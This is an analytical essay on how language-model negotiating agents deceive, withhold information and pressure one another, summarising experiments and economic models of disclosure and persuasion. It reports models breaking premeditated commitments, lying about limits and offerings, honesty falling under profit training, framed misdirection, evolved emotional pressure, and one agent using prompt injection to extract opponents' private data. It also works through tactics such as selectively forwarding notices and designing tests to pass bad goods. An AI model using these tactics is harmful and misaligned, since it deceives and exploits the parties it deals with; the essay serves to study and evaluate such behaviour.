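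Language models often produce a figure without looking it up. If A makes up the number 40, A neither believes nor disbelieves it. The third part of the definition requires only that the speaker does not believe the claim, so a made-up number can meet this condition. Whether A has deceived B then depends on whether A picked the number to win B's agreement.

Promises raise a different problem because people and agents change their minds. If A promises to pay back 10 next quarter, intends to do so, and drops the plan only when its supplier raises prices, it has broken a promise but has not lied. Distinguishing a lie from an honest promise that was later broken requires a record of what A planned when it made the promise.

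Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such records in *When Agents Lie*. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then acted. An agent broke a commitment if it did something other than what it had announced. Shi and colleagues counted the break as premeditated if the action matched the agent's private plan.

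One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish and let the others share the cost. They earn 3 points each if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7 percent of the time, and in more than 90 percent of those cases it had described the switch in its private plans. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everybody loses unless one agent makes a sacrifice, the same model had planned only 4.5 percent of its broken commitments in advance, so nearly all of them look like changes of mind.

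Other models' honesty varied just as much between games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in one game and broke 61.9 percent in another. A model's honesty in one kind of negotiation is therefore weak evidence that it will be honest in another.

A private plan is only text that the model wrote on request, and it may not reflect what produced the action. Each agent also had to state separately what it would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. A broken commitment also does not necessarily hurt anyone. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4 percent of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and all five copies came out ahead, with an average of 2.99 points.

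### Whether lying pays

Standard theory predicts that an agent that knows the other side's limit while hiding its own will take most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this with five language models haggling over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round, the buyer and seller each named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing. Depending on the condition, both agents knew both limits, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or each knew only its own limit and the range in which the other's lay. Each model played both roles, 80 times in each condition.

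GPT-5.2 then rated the honesty of the informed agents, using the transcripts and the true limits, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). When only one side was informed, all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. A score of 1 means the statements were misleading but technically true, so much of the deception was selective information rather than lying. A second judge, GLM 5.2, found outright lies more often. In one of the blatant cases, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 gave a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

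The dishonesty was not profitable. Buyers who did not know the seller's limit took 58 to 70 percent of the surplus from sellers who knew the buyer's limit, and uninformed sellers took 62 to 68 percent from informed buyers. The uninformed agents opened with prices beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both limits were known. Their ignorance had the same effect as committing to a tough position. The informed agents conceded more than usual, perhaps because knowing that a deal was possible made them eager to settle.

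Miceli-Barone and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2's negotiations without messages, leaving only the prices. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, so the informed seller did better when it could not talk, whereas a successful liar would be expected to do worse.

The set-up probably helped the uninformed side. The buyers' and sellers' ranges never overlapped, so an uninformed agent always knew that a deal was possible and could safely open near the far end of the other's range. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not show the reversal.

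Training for profit made that smaller model a tougher and less honest negotiator. The researchers rewarded it only for its own share of the surplus, then tested it against untrained opponents. Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45 percent of the surplus, and trained sellers by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the training method. The buyers' honesty fell by 0.35 points and the sellers' by up to 0.72, although deception was not part of the reward. With one method, the sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on the average deal.

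It is less clear how much of that gain came from lying. The trained buyers' price advantage almost vanished without messages, so the messages evidently mattered. Trained sellers kept their high prices without messages but closed only 2.5 percent of deals instead of 63 percent. In one published comparison, a version trained in both roles sent the same bland pleasantries as before training, and only its prices had become more aggressive.

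*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on agents lying about what they offer. Two agents compete for a contract, and each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and delivery times. A client agent chooses between them based on what they tell it, and an auditor that can see the profiles counts the false claims. The researchers ran 50 scenarios with six models from 2025.

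When each bidder submitted a single proposal and the instructions did not mention deception, the bidders made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions. Explicit permission to deceive raised this to between 90 and 98 percent, but no model won more than 12 percent of its bids either way. When the bidders could question each other over several turns, permission did not raise the win rate in any of the seven pairings tested. Between Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max, the win rate was 80 percent without permission and 66 percent with it.

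The agents benefited far more from reviewing the transcript after a session and rewriting their own instructions once. When GPT-5 had no permission to deceive, its win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent after this revision, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64 to 78 percent.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins, but the two increases may have separate causes, because a rewrite can improve a bid in many ways. When the researchers steered the revisions towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract with deception in only about 40 percent of its turns, though it still made more than five separate false claims per session. Better evidence that lying helped comes from nine scenarios the agents had not practised on. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with strategies steered towards deception, while Qwen won 67 percent with its honesty-steered strategy. But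 nine scenarios is a small sample, and lying carried little risk because the client could not check any claim.

Most of the false claims were deliberate. The agents wrote down their reasoning as they revised, and when nobody steered them toward or away from deception, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 percent of turns and Qwen in 60 percent.

### Bluffs that both sides expect

Many negotiators would say that misstating a price limit deceives nobody, because everyone expects it. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Carson imagines two hardened negotiators who each know that the other routinely misstates their limits. When one says "That is the highest I can go", neither treats this as a guarantee that it is true, so by Carson's definition it is not a lie. Roy Sorensen, another philosopher, defines lying as asserting what one does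 not believe, and counts a negotiator's falsehood as a lie even when it fools no one.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying from deception. Whether a message is a lie depends only on the accepted meaning of its words. Deception depends on the listener, because a message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. If every agent doubles its fallback and B knows this, B halves the number it hears and the split stays at 50/50. The agents have all lied, but B is not deceived. B also avoids being deceived if it ignores such claims.

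But B may know how often agents lie without knowing which ones are lying. Suppose it negotiates with four agents. Two have a fallback of 40 and tell B so. The other two have a fallback of 20, but only one admits it, while the other claims 40. B knows that one of the three agents claiming 40 is lying, but not which. Their average fallback is 33.3, and if B uses that figure, it gives each of them 56.7. The liar gets 56.7 instead of 50, even though B has reasoned correctly.

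B loses nothing overall, because it averages 45 over the four deals, as it would have if everyone had been honest. The two agents whose fallback really is 40 lose, because they get 57 instead of 60. The lie works only because some agents with a low fallback are honest. If all of them claimed 40, B would learn nothing from the claim. Sobel describes a similar effect in models where some speakers share the listener's interests. Their presence makes everyone's messages more credible, which gives the other speakers more opportunity to deceive.

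Carson's argument also holds only if both sides know that they are playing a bluffing game. *The Moral Poker Face* objects to a related defence of bluffing because people in everyday situations lack the shared knowledge that poker players have. Carson's example covers only price limits. A buyer who expects a seller to exaggerate its minimum price does not necessarily expect it to lie about what it is selling.

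AI agents do not behave much like Carson's negotiators. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also had the judge rate credulity, from 0 for an agent that ignores the other side's claims to 4 for one that trusts them fully, with 2 for critical evaluation. Uninformed agents facing an informed opponent leaned towards trust, with averages between 2.25 and 2.69. When neither side knew the other's limit, the averages fell to between 1.44 and 2.05, which suggests some wariness, but the second judge put the sellers in that condition above 2.2. Training for profit did not make the buyers more sceptical, and it made them slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit. Trust did not obviously harm these agents, though, since the uninformed side got the better deals.

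Believing false announcements greatly reduced a Llama agent's earnings in the restaurant game. Shi and colleagues had a single Llama agent play with four copies of GPT-5.2. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and they then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned 0.82 points per round, while the others earned 2.37. When it played with four copies of Claude, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though every agent saw after each round what the others had actually ordered. Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, because it then had more false announcements to believe.

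Claude and GPT-5.2 did not fool each other. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both truthfully announced the expensive dish. The lone Claude agent and the GPT-5.2 majority earned 2 points each throughout, so the early lies gained neither side anything. The objection about expected bluffs holds for this pair but not for Llama, although the false announcements were much the same. A constraint layer therefore can't determine from A's message alone whether B will be deceived.

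The harm also depended on the game. Shi and colleagues found large gaps only in the Diner's Dilemma, where an agent that acts on a false announcement directly enriches the agent that made it. Acting on a false announcement has the same effect when agents divide a fixed total of 100.

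## Selective information

An agent can use selective information to mislead a listener without saying anything false. It chooses, orders or withholds true statements so that the listener draws a conclusion useful to the agent.

Suppose A's firm manages the account for the shared pool of computing time, so the pool's operator sends all its notices to agent A. The operator sends three notices of maintenance shutdowns in the weeks when B's firm would need the pool, and a fourth notice that a reserve system will run every job as usual during the shutdowns. A forwards only the first three to B. Everything in them is true, but B concludes that its firm could make nothing alone and lowers its estimate of its own fallback from 20 to zero, although its real fallback is still 20. An equal split of the apparent surplus then gives A 60 and B 40, the same result as if A had filled the pool.

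The behavioural definition of deception covers this case, because it does not require a false statement. A has deceived B without lying to it.

### Silence, omission, emphasis and test design

A could produce the same false belief in several ways, and B would need different knowledge to notice each of them.

| Form | What A does | What B would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | B has heard about the shutdowns from another customer. A knows about the reserve and does not mention it. | That A has more information |
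| Partial disclosure | A forwards three of the four notices. | How many notices there were |
| Misleading emphasis | A forwards all four, describes the shutdowns at length and leaves the reserve to the last attachment. | Which notice matters most |
| Test design | A invites B to try the pool, and picks the one hour when jobs fail because the operator is switching to the reserve. | How A picked the hour |

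*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, describes language model agents using silence in this way while gathering resources in a simulation.

Negotiators also withhold a lot of information without misleading anyone. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, classifies concealing one's true preferences to gain a bargaining advantage as "strategic omission". By that standard nearly every negotiator deceives, since a buyer who announces the most it would pay will probably end up paying it. The notices about the pool are different because they concern B's position, not A's, and because A used some of them to create a false belief.

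### Why silence can give the facts away

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie or because the law forbids it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. The economist Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently in 1981, according to lecture notes from Duke University (2025).

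Economists call this argument unravelling because it works one step at a time. Suppose the operator's notices prove whether B's fallback is 0, 10 or 20. The three values are equally likely beforehand, and B knows that A has the notices. A can show them or stay silent, but cannot forge them. Under an equal split of the surplus, A gets 60 if B believes its own fallback is 0, 55 if B believes it is 10, and 50 if B believes it is 20.

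1. If B ignored A's silence, it would estimate its fallback at 10 and A would get 55. An A with proof of zero would rather show it and get 60.
2. B can work this out, so it takes silence to mean 10 or 20, which average 15. A silent A now gets 52.50, and an A with proof of 10 would rather show it and get 55.
3. Only an A with proof of 20 has any reason left to stay silent. B therefore takes silence to mean 20, and A gets 50, exactly what it would have got by showing the notices.

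By this reasoning, B should have asked why A, which receives all the operator's notices, sent only the ones that helped A. A acted like the salesman in a version of Milgrom's model, who reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest. But B can ask this only if it knows that A receives every notice. An agent that receives three notices won't realise that one is missing unless it expects four.

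Unravelling also fails when B cannot tell whether A knows anything. Jung and Kwon (1988) analysed this problem for company managers and investors in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Suppose the example covers twelve negotiations. In six of them A has no notices, and B's fallback averages 10. In the other six A has proof of B's fallback, which is 0 twice, 10 twice and 20 twice. If A hides only the proof of 20, it is silent in eight negotiations, the six without notices and the two with a fallback of 20. B's fallback averages 12.5 over those eight, so a B that reasons correctly lets a silent A have 53.75. An A with proof of 20 gains 3.75 by hiding it. An A that knows nothing gets 53.75 instead of 55, because B cannot distinguish it from one that is hiding proof.

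The same work suggests a way to detect the concealment later. If investors learn bad news independently, and the managers then produce information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers must have been holding that information back. Similarly, if B learns about the reserve from someone else, and A promptly produces an old document showing that the reserve can run only half of B's jobs, A evidently had the document all along.

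A cost of disclosure has a similar effect. As the Duke University notes explain, silence may then mean only that the news was not good enough to be worth the cost, so the listener need not assume the worst. Suppose showing the notices cost A 3. A would get 52 after the cost by proving a fallback of 10, but 52.50 by staying silent, as long as B took silence to mean a fallback of 10 or 20. If B took silence to mean 20, A would show the proof, so either outcome can be an equilibrium. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives a reason to expect the less informative one. In its model, whenever an equilibrium with partial disclosure exists, the one with full disclosure fails neologism-proofness, a standard test of credibility.

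Language models may not be suspicious enough to draw inferences from what an opponent leaves out. In haggling experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that did not know the other side's limit tended to trust an opponent that knew theirs. An agent that takes the three notices at face value and ignores the missing one accepts 40.

### Designing the evidence

A speaker that has to report every result can still choose what to test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether that choice helps the speaker when the listener is perfectly rational and knows the speaker's motives. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by changing incentives or making an action easier. In the 2011 paper's example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge, but the same arithmetic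 applies to a sale.

Suppose A has 100 used servers to sell. 30 are good and 70 are bad, but neither agent knows which. B buys a server if it has at least a 0.5 chance of being good. A chooses a test, B knows how the test works, and A reports every result honestly.

- Without a test, each server has a 0.3 chance of being good, so B buys none.
- With a perfect test, B buys the 30 good ones.
- With a test that passes every good server and 3/7 of the bad ones, 30 good and 30 bad servers pass. A server that passes has exactly a 0.5 chance of being good, so B buys all 60.

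A cannot do better than 60. If the test passed any more bad servers, fewer than half of those passing would be good and B would buy none. If it failed a good server, A would lose that sale and also the sale of the bad server that the good one made acceptable.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general method for finding the best test. The method plots the chance of a sale against B's belief that the server is good. The chance is zero for any belief below 0.5 and one from there upwards. A test splits B's initial belief into several possible later ones, and the only restriction is that these must average out to the initial belief. In this case B ends up at 0.5 for 60 percent of the servers and at zero for the other 40 percent, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A straight line on the plot from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) shows the chance of a sale that A can achieve with tests that leave B at one of those two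 beliefs. At B's initial belief of 0.3, that chance is 0.6.

B loses nothing by this on average. If it gets one point for each correct decision, it scores 70 without a test, because it refuses all 100 servers and is right about 70. With A's test, it buys 60 and is right about 30 of them, then refuses the other 40 and is right about all of them, so it again scores 70. With a perfect test, B would score 100 and A would sell half as many servers. Other tests may leave a rational buyer better off than no test would, but none can leave it worse off on average, because it can always ignore the result.

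It is therefore hard to call such a test interference. A has given B a new kind of evidence, and B has used it correctly. B's complaint is that A could have given it a better test, but a seller that offers no test does no more for B, and few people would call that interference. The test does, however, harm B under the counterfactual measure. If the default is no test, B would have refused the 30 bad servers that it bought, so the expected harm is 0.3 points per server, and the 30 good purchases do not offset it. But every honest test that sometimes passes a bad server harms B in this sense, so the measure can't single out the seller that designed its test for profit.

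B's guarantee holds only while B knows how the test works and sees every result. Suppose A secretly retests each server that fails and reports only the second result. About 47 of the 70 bad servers now pass on the first or second test. If B still thinks A tests each server once, it buys 77 servers and makes only 53 correct decisions, 17 fewer than if it had never listened to A. If B wrongly believed that the test was perfect, A could pass all 100 servers and B would be right about only 30 of them. The model also holds the terms of the sale fixed, whereas in a negotiation A could raise its price once a server had passed.

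Test design is less useful for dividing the 100, because the equal-split formula has no threshold like B's 0.5. A's share falls by half a unit for every unit B's expected fallback rises. A test that sometimes makes B more pessimistic about the pool must at other times make it more optimistic, and the effects on A's share cancel out. If B understands how A chose its evidence, A's average share is the same whatever A tests or discloses. The 60/40 split in the example therefore occurred because B misjudged how A had picked the notices, or did not think about it.

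### Misdirection between language models

In *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, Starace and Soule (2026) built a system to mislead other language models and counted how often it used falsehoods. The targets, copies of the small, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, played a text adventure. Each played one of 36 characters, defined by one of nine moral outlooks from Dungeons & Dragons and one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed). Before each decision, a target could ask the deceptive system, which acted as its adviser, one question.

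The adviser worked in two steps. First, a model received a character opposite to the target's and chose the action that character would like best. A second model then described the action in a way that would appeal to the target's real motive. For example, it might tell a target that cared about safety how safe a greedy character's preferred action would be. The researchers never asked either model to deceive anyone, and the first model's advice was sincere for the character it received.

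Starace and Soule classed 88.5 percent of the adviser's 35,369 answers as misdirection, meaning true statements framed to steer the target. Another 10.5 percent contained fabrications, and the last 1 percent were failed outputs. Fact-checking would therefore have exposed about one answer in ten. Targets behaved consistently with their characters in 39.3 percent of games without the adviser and 32.0 percent with it. Explorers accounted for most of this drop, falling from 49.6 to 34.5 percent, while the drops for the other three motives were between 4 and 6 points and not statistically significant. Explorers also followed the adviser's recommendations least often, in 58 percent of cases, so an overseer who measured influence by how often targets followed recommendations would have judged explorers the least affected, although their behavior changed most.

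The 88.5 percent is a share of all answers, including the roughly 38 percent that the targets did not follow, although the paper's abstract and Starace's dissertation *Which Truths to Tell* (2026), which includes the experiment, both describe it as a share of successful deceptions. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one published exchange, a target asked how far away a knight was. The adviser replied that joining the knight's patrols would bring a steady income and perhaps hidden treasures, and the researchers counted this as misdirection. The excerpt of the scene printed with the exchange mentions bandits and volunteers but neither pay nor treasure, so the answer looks at least partly invented.

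The design also explains much of the high share of misdirection, since a system whose parts both have honest-looking jobs will produce few outright lies. Starace and Soule suggest that safety training, which discourages falsehoods, pushed the models towards framing, but they did not compare these models with ones that lacked such training. They also gave the adviser each target's true character instead of making it guess, which probably made it more effective. They compared its targets with players who had no adviser, but some of the drop might come from taking any advice, so players with an honest adviser would have been a better comparison. On the other hand, a single question per decision gave the adviser little opportunity to influence its target, and a long negotiation would give it more.

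The 88.5 percent figure therefore describes one system and is not an estimate for language models in general. Miceli-Barone and colleagues provide better evidence for bargaining. Their informed agents had no components designed to deceive, but received honesty ratings close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true.

### The case against full disclosure

A designer might require every agent to disclose everything it knows if checking facts misses most selective information. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with ten models. The agents always knew their own values or costs. The researchers varied whether they also received a rough indication of the other side's values or costs, such as a ranking, or the exact figures.

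The exact figures did the most damage in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time and could not revise it. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Exact figures lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gains fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum, and with Grok 4.7 from 97.4 to 62.1 percent.

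The agents had used the figures to demand better terms. Suppose a seller has a cost of 20 and a buyer would pay up to 80. A seller that knows the buyer's limit might ask for 65, and a buyer that knows the seller's cost might offer 35. They then fail to trade and miss out on a joint gain of 60 that more modest demands would have secured. With exact figures, sellers running on every model asked for higher markups over their costs, and buyers on all but one model offered further below their values. The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1953 that extra information cannot hurt a rational agent deciding alone, because the agent can ignore it, but in a market the information also changes what everyone else demands.

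Greedy agents do unusually badly in an auction that allows only one price. When a single buyer and seller could exchange up to six messages, exact figures improved the results for seven of the ten models. The researchers scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal division of the gains, with a 60/40 split earning 0.96. Agents running on Grok 4.7, one of the three exceptions, went from agreeing 80 percent of the time to always agreeing, but the average score of their deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A deal that scores 0.17 gives one side about 96 percent of the gains.

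In a third game, agents bartered goods that they valued differently. With two kinds of goods, exact figures reduced the total gains for some models and increased them for others. With ten kinds, beneficial trades were harder to find, and exact figures helped nine of the ten models. When the researchers gave the figures to a neutral mediator, a third agent that proposed trades for the other two to accept or reject, the total gains came close to the maximum.

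Being the only side to know the other's figures helped agents only in some settings. For all four models tested, sellers in auctions got a larger share of the gains when only they had exact figures, and a smaller share when only the buyers did. In one-to-one bargaining, an informed agent that moved second could still get less than its uninformed opponent.

The markets were artificial, with known values, and the researchers ran the models at a low reasoning setting. Agents could choose what else to reveal while they bartered or bargained, but the researchers varied only the facts in each agent's instructions, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of a negotiator's selective disclosure. Most importantly for A and B, the researchers withheld only facts about the other side. Their results are a good reason to let A keep its own fallback private, but they do not show that anyone gains when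 A misleads B about B's own fallback.

Even an agent that wants only to help may have reason to hide things. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied an AI assistant that shares a person's goals exactly, in situations where each can see things that the other can't. An action interferes with observations, in their sense, if another action would have had the same effects on the world and given the person strictly more information about it. (This is not the kind of interference that the non-interference rule forbids.)

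In the main example from Emmons and colleagues, a person asks a computer which versions of a piece of software are available to install. Some versions will not work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove versions from the list before the person sees it. It should remove the ones that won't work, so that any version the person picks will work. Emmons and colleagues conclude that in some situations every optimal pair of strategies for the person and the assistant requires the assistant to hide observations.

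Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything, and neither does one that can send the person unlimited messages, since it can explain which versions work. They add that in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work learns more from the short list than from the full one. The filtering therefore hides nothing when judged as a whole strategy, and they prove that some optimal strategy always has this property.

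People's mistakes give the assistant another reason to leave out information. Suppose someone must choose between two settings, one worthless and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, and a long manual also gives its exact value. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of error in which people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. After reading the summary, the person compares 0 with an average of 4 and chooses correctly about 98 percent of the time. After reading the manual, the person almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1. The average result is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

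These excuses hardly apply to A, because it can send B messages and profits from B's mistakes. But a rule that required A to give B all the information it could would also forbid useful summaries. If A had written only that maintenance was coming and that every job would run as usual, B would have received far fewer facts than the three notices gave it, but would still have set its fallback at 20.

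## Pressure and other persuasion that is not argument

An agent can get a worse deal in a negotiation even when it knows every relevant fact. Suppose A and B both know that a joint order is worth 100 and that each could make 20 alone. A opens by demanding 90, which B would never accept because it would leave B with only 10. B responds by asking for 70, which would leave A with 30. They meet halfway, and A gets 60. If A had opened at 70, the midpoint would have given each of them 50. B learned nothing new from the demand for 90 about the order or what either could make alone, but the demand raised A's share by 10.

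Psychologists call this influence of a first number on later ones anchoring. Other tactics also work without deceiving B or withholding a fact. A can plead, express anger, flatter B, rush it, or send text that B's model treats as an instruction instead of a claim.

If A invents a deadline to hurry B, it is making a deceptive offer. If A really will leave at noon, B has a good reason to compare the 40 on offer with its fallback of 20, and A is just bargaining hard. A deadline can also leave B so little time to think that it accepts terms it would have refused after a few more steps of reasoning.

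### What philosophers mean by manipulation

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle sorts the main accounts into three groups.

- **Bypassing reason:** the manipulator influences people without engaging their capacity to reason, as hypnosis might. Anchoring fits fairly well, since B would hardly cite A's demand for 90 as a reason to settle for 40. A guilt trip fits badly, because it does offer a reason, although a poor one.
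- **Trickery:** the manipulator induces a faulty state of mind. This can be a false belief, but also an emotion that the situation doesn't warrant, such as the jealousy that Iago stirs up in Othello.
- **Pressure:** the manipulator makes refusal unpleasant without going as far as coercion. Someone who pesters a friend into lending money has neither tricked the friend nor bypassed the friend's reason.

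Each account misses cases that another one covers, so some philosophers count an act as manipulation if it involves either trickery or pressure.

The accounts need adapting when the target is a language model. All text reaches the model by the same route, so nobody can identify a point inside it where reasoning gives way to something else. But an evaluator can send B the same offer twice, worded calmly once and angrily once. If B concedes more to the angry version, the terms of the offer can't explain the difference. B may still have made a sensible inference, because anger can be evidence that A is about to walk out. If A faked the anger, that is trickery. Pressure is the hardest idea to apply to a model. Pestering works on people because they dislike it, and it is unclear whether a model dislikes anything. However, a delay that costs B's firm money puts pressure on B whether or not B can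 dislike it.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed four criteria for manipulation by machines. A system has an incentive if influencing the target would earn it more reward, and intent if it acts as though it were pursuing that influence, regardless of its internal workings. The influence is covert to the extent that the target is unaware of it, and harmful if it damages the target's interests. Their definition uses the first three criteria but not harm, since people can manipulate someone for that person's own good. It explicitly allows the target to be another agent.

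Incentive and intent concern the manipulator, so they carry over unchanged. Harm carries over if B's losses are taken to be its firm's losses. Covertness is less useful because A's demand for 90 is open and still works. Warning people about a trick often helps them resist it, but a model may be able to describe a tactic accurately and still give in to it.

### Emotions selected for their effect

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, searched automatically for emotional strategies that get buyers a lower price. Before each message, the buyer's model received a line telling it what it felt, such as anger. A policy was mainly a table of probabilities for moving from each of seven states (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral) to the next. The program started with random policies and had buyers haggle with them. It favoured those that scored well, combined parts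 of them, made random changes and repeated the process, usually for five generations. Apart from a constant, the score was:

Score = savings ÷ (1 + log of the number of rounds), or zero if there was no deal

The buyers and sellers ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, in all nine pairings. They haggled over 20 items priced from $50 to $5,000. The sellers received no emotional instructions.

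Buyers with evolved policies got the biggest discounts in every pairing, nearly always reached a deal, and took fewer rounds than buyers with one fixed emotion or none. In a test of how the policies improved, the average discount rose from 11.4 percent after one generation to 41.7 percent after five. Fixed emotions had more limited effects, which depended on the seller's model. Sellers running on GPT-5-mini conceded to buyers who showed anger or disgust, and those running on DeepSeek conceded to buyers who showed sadness or fear. Gemini sellers barely reacted to a fixed emotion but still conceded to the evolved policies. Negative emotions sometimes got buyers better prices but also made the talks more likely to fail.

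Long and colleagues suggest that models respond to another model's anger because they have learned from human writing which responses usually follow an angry message. The emotional cue then steers the reply whether or not the seller feels anything. The gains may be narrow, however, because the researchers tested each policy on the same opponents it had evolved against.

Long and colleagues also report more familiar sales tactics, such as threatening to raise the price unless the buyer commits within five rounds, and making false claims about an item's condition or the demand for it. In their view, agents learned these tactics to maximise their own payoff, even at the other side's expense, and so learned to exploit biases and emotional weaknesses. The score does reward only price, agreement and speed, so a discount won by pressure counts as much as one won by argument. But they attribute these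 tactics to the sellers, and only the buyers' policies evolved. The sellers may have reproduced sales talk from their training data. The explanation fits the buyers better, because nobody told the program to favour any emotion and it kept whichever sequences earned a discount.

### Warmth, dominance and hidden instructions

Anger did not look like a winning strategy in a much larger contest led by MIT researchers. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people from more than 40 countries write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations. Those in the final round were over a chair, a rental contract and a job. Another model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness and self-advocacy).

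Warm agents earned more overall, mainly because they reached more deals. They asked more questions, thanked the other side more often and used more positive language. But among the rental and job negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, while dominant agents earned more. This is some evidence against the idea that flattery wins concessions from a language model, because warm agents should then have got better terms in the deals they made. The evidence is limited, because warm agents may have rescued difficult negotiations in which there was little to gain, and the contestants chose their own instructions instead of receiving them at random.

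Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side will stay at the table even if the other is rude. An agent that has already weakened its opponent's fallback therefore has less reason to be pleasant.

One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection to try to make its opponents reveal private information. Prompt injection means sending text that the receiving model treats as an instruction. A person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, as Walsh points out, but developers design language models to follow instructions.

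Suppose A sends a message that leads B to accept 40 as though its own firm had ordered it to. An evaluator could show B the same text clearly labelled as coming from A. If B ignores it, the original message had deceived B about who was giving the order. If B still obeys, its beliefs about the source made no difference, which is about as clear a case of bypassing reason as software can provide. Critch's infiltration measure is zero in both cases, because the text arrives through B's perceptions. If B replies by disclosing its reservation price, exfiltration is also zero, because B sent the number in an ordinary message. Yet during the negotiation, the effect may be the same as if A had edited B's instructions.

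### When one agent is simply better

Much of a weaker agent's loss involves no trick of this kind. In December 2026 Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement, as relayed in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), did not name the models or the winner, but the numbers match those in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, an April study by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026). The five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

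Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. The seller posted a price, the buyer responded, and they had up to ten rounds to agree. Each was given only its own reservation price, but both could look up the product's past high and low prices. For 200 of the products, the seller's reservation price was above the buyer's, so the right result was no deal.

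| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Sales below its own limit when no good deal existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, so the extreme opening rarely lost it a deal, and it closed 95.6 percent of the sales that could benefit both sides. Although buyers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest and settled the soonest, they closed the fewest deals, at 86.4 percent.

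Bergemann and colleagues gave all five models the same negotiating advice, which included aggressive opening offers, precise numbers and pressure tactics. The table therefore shows how well each model carried out that advice, not which models would choose such tactics unprompted.

One way to tell whether o3 was manipulating its opponents or just bargaining well is to ask whether a tactic would still work on a careful opponent. Patience and thorough preparation would still work, and so would finding a trade that gives each side what it values most, because the opponent has a good reason to accept it. Extreme anchors, displays of anger and injected instructions mostly work because the opponent makes a mistake.

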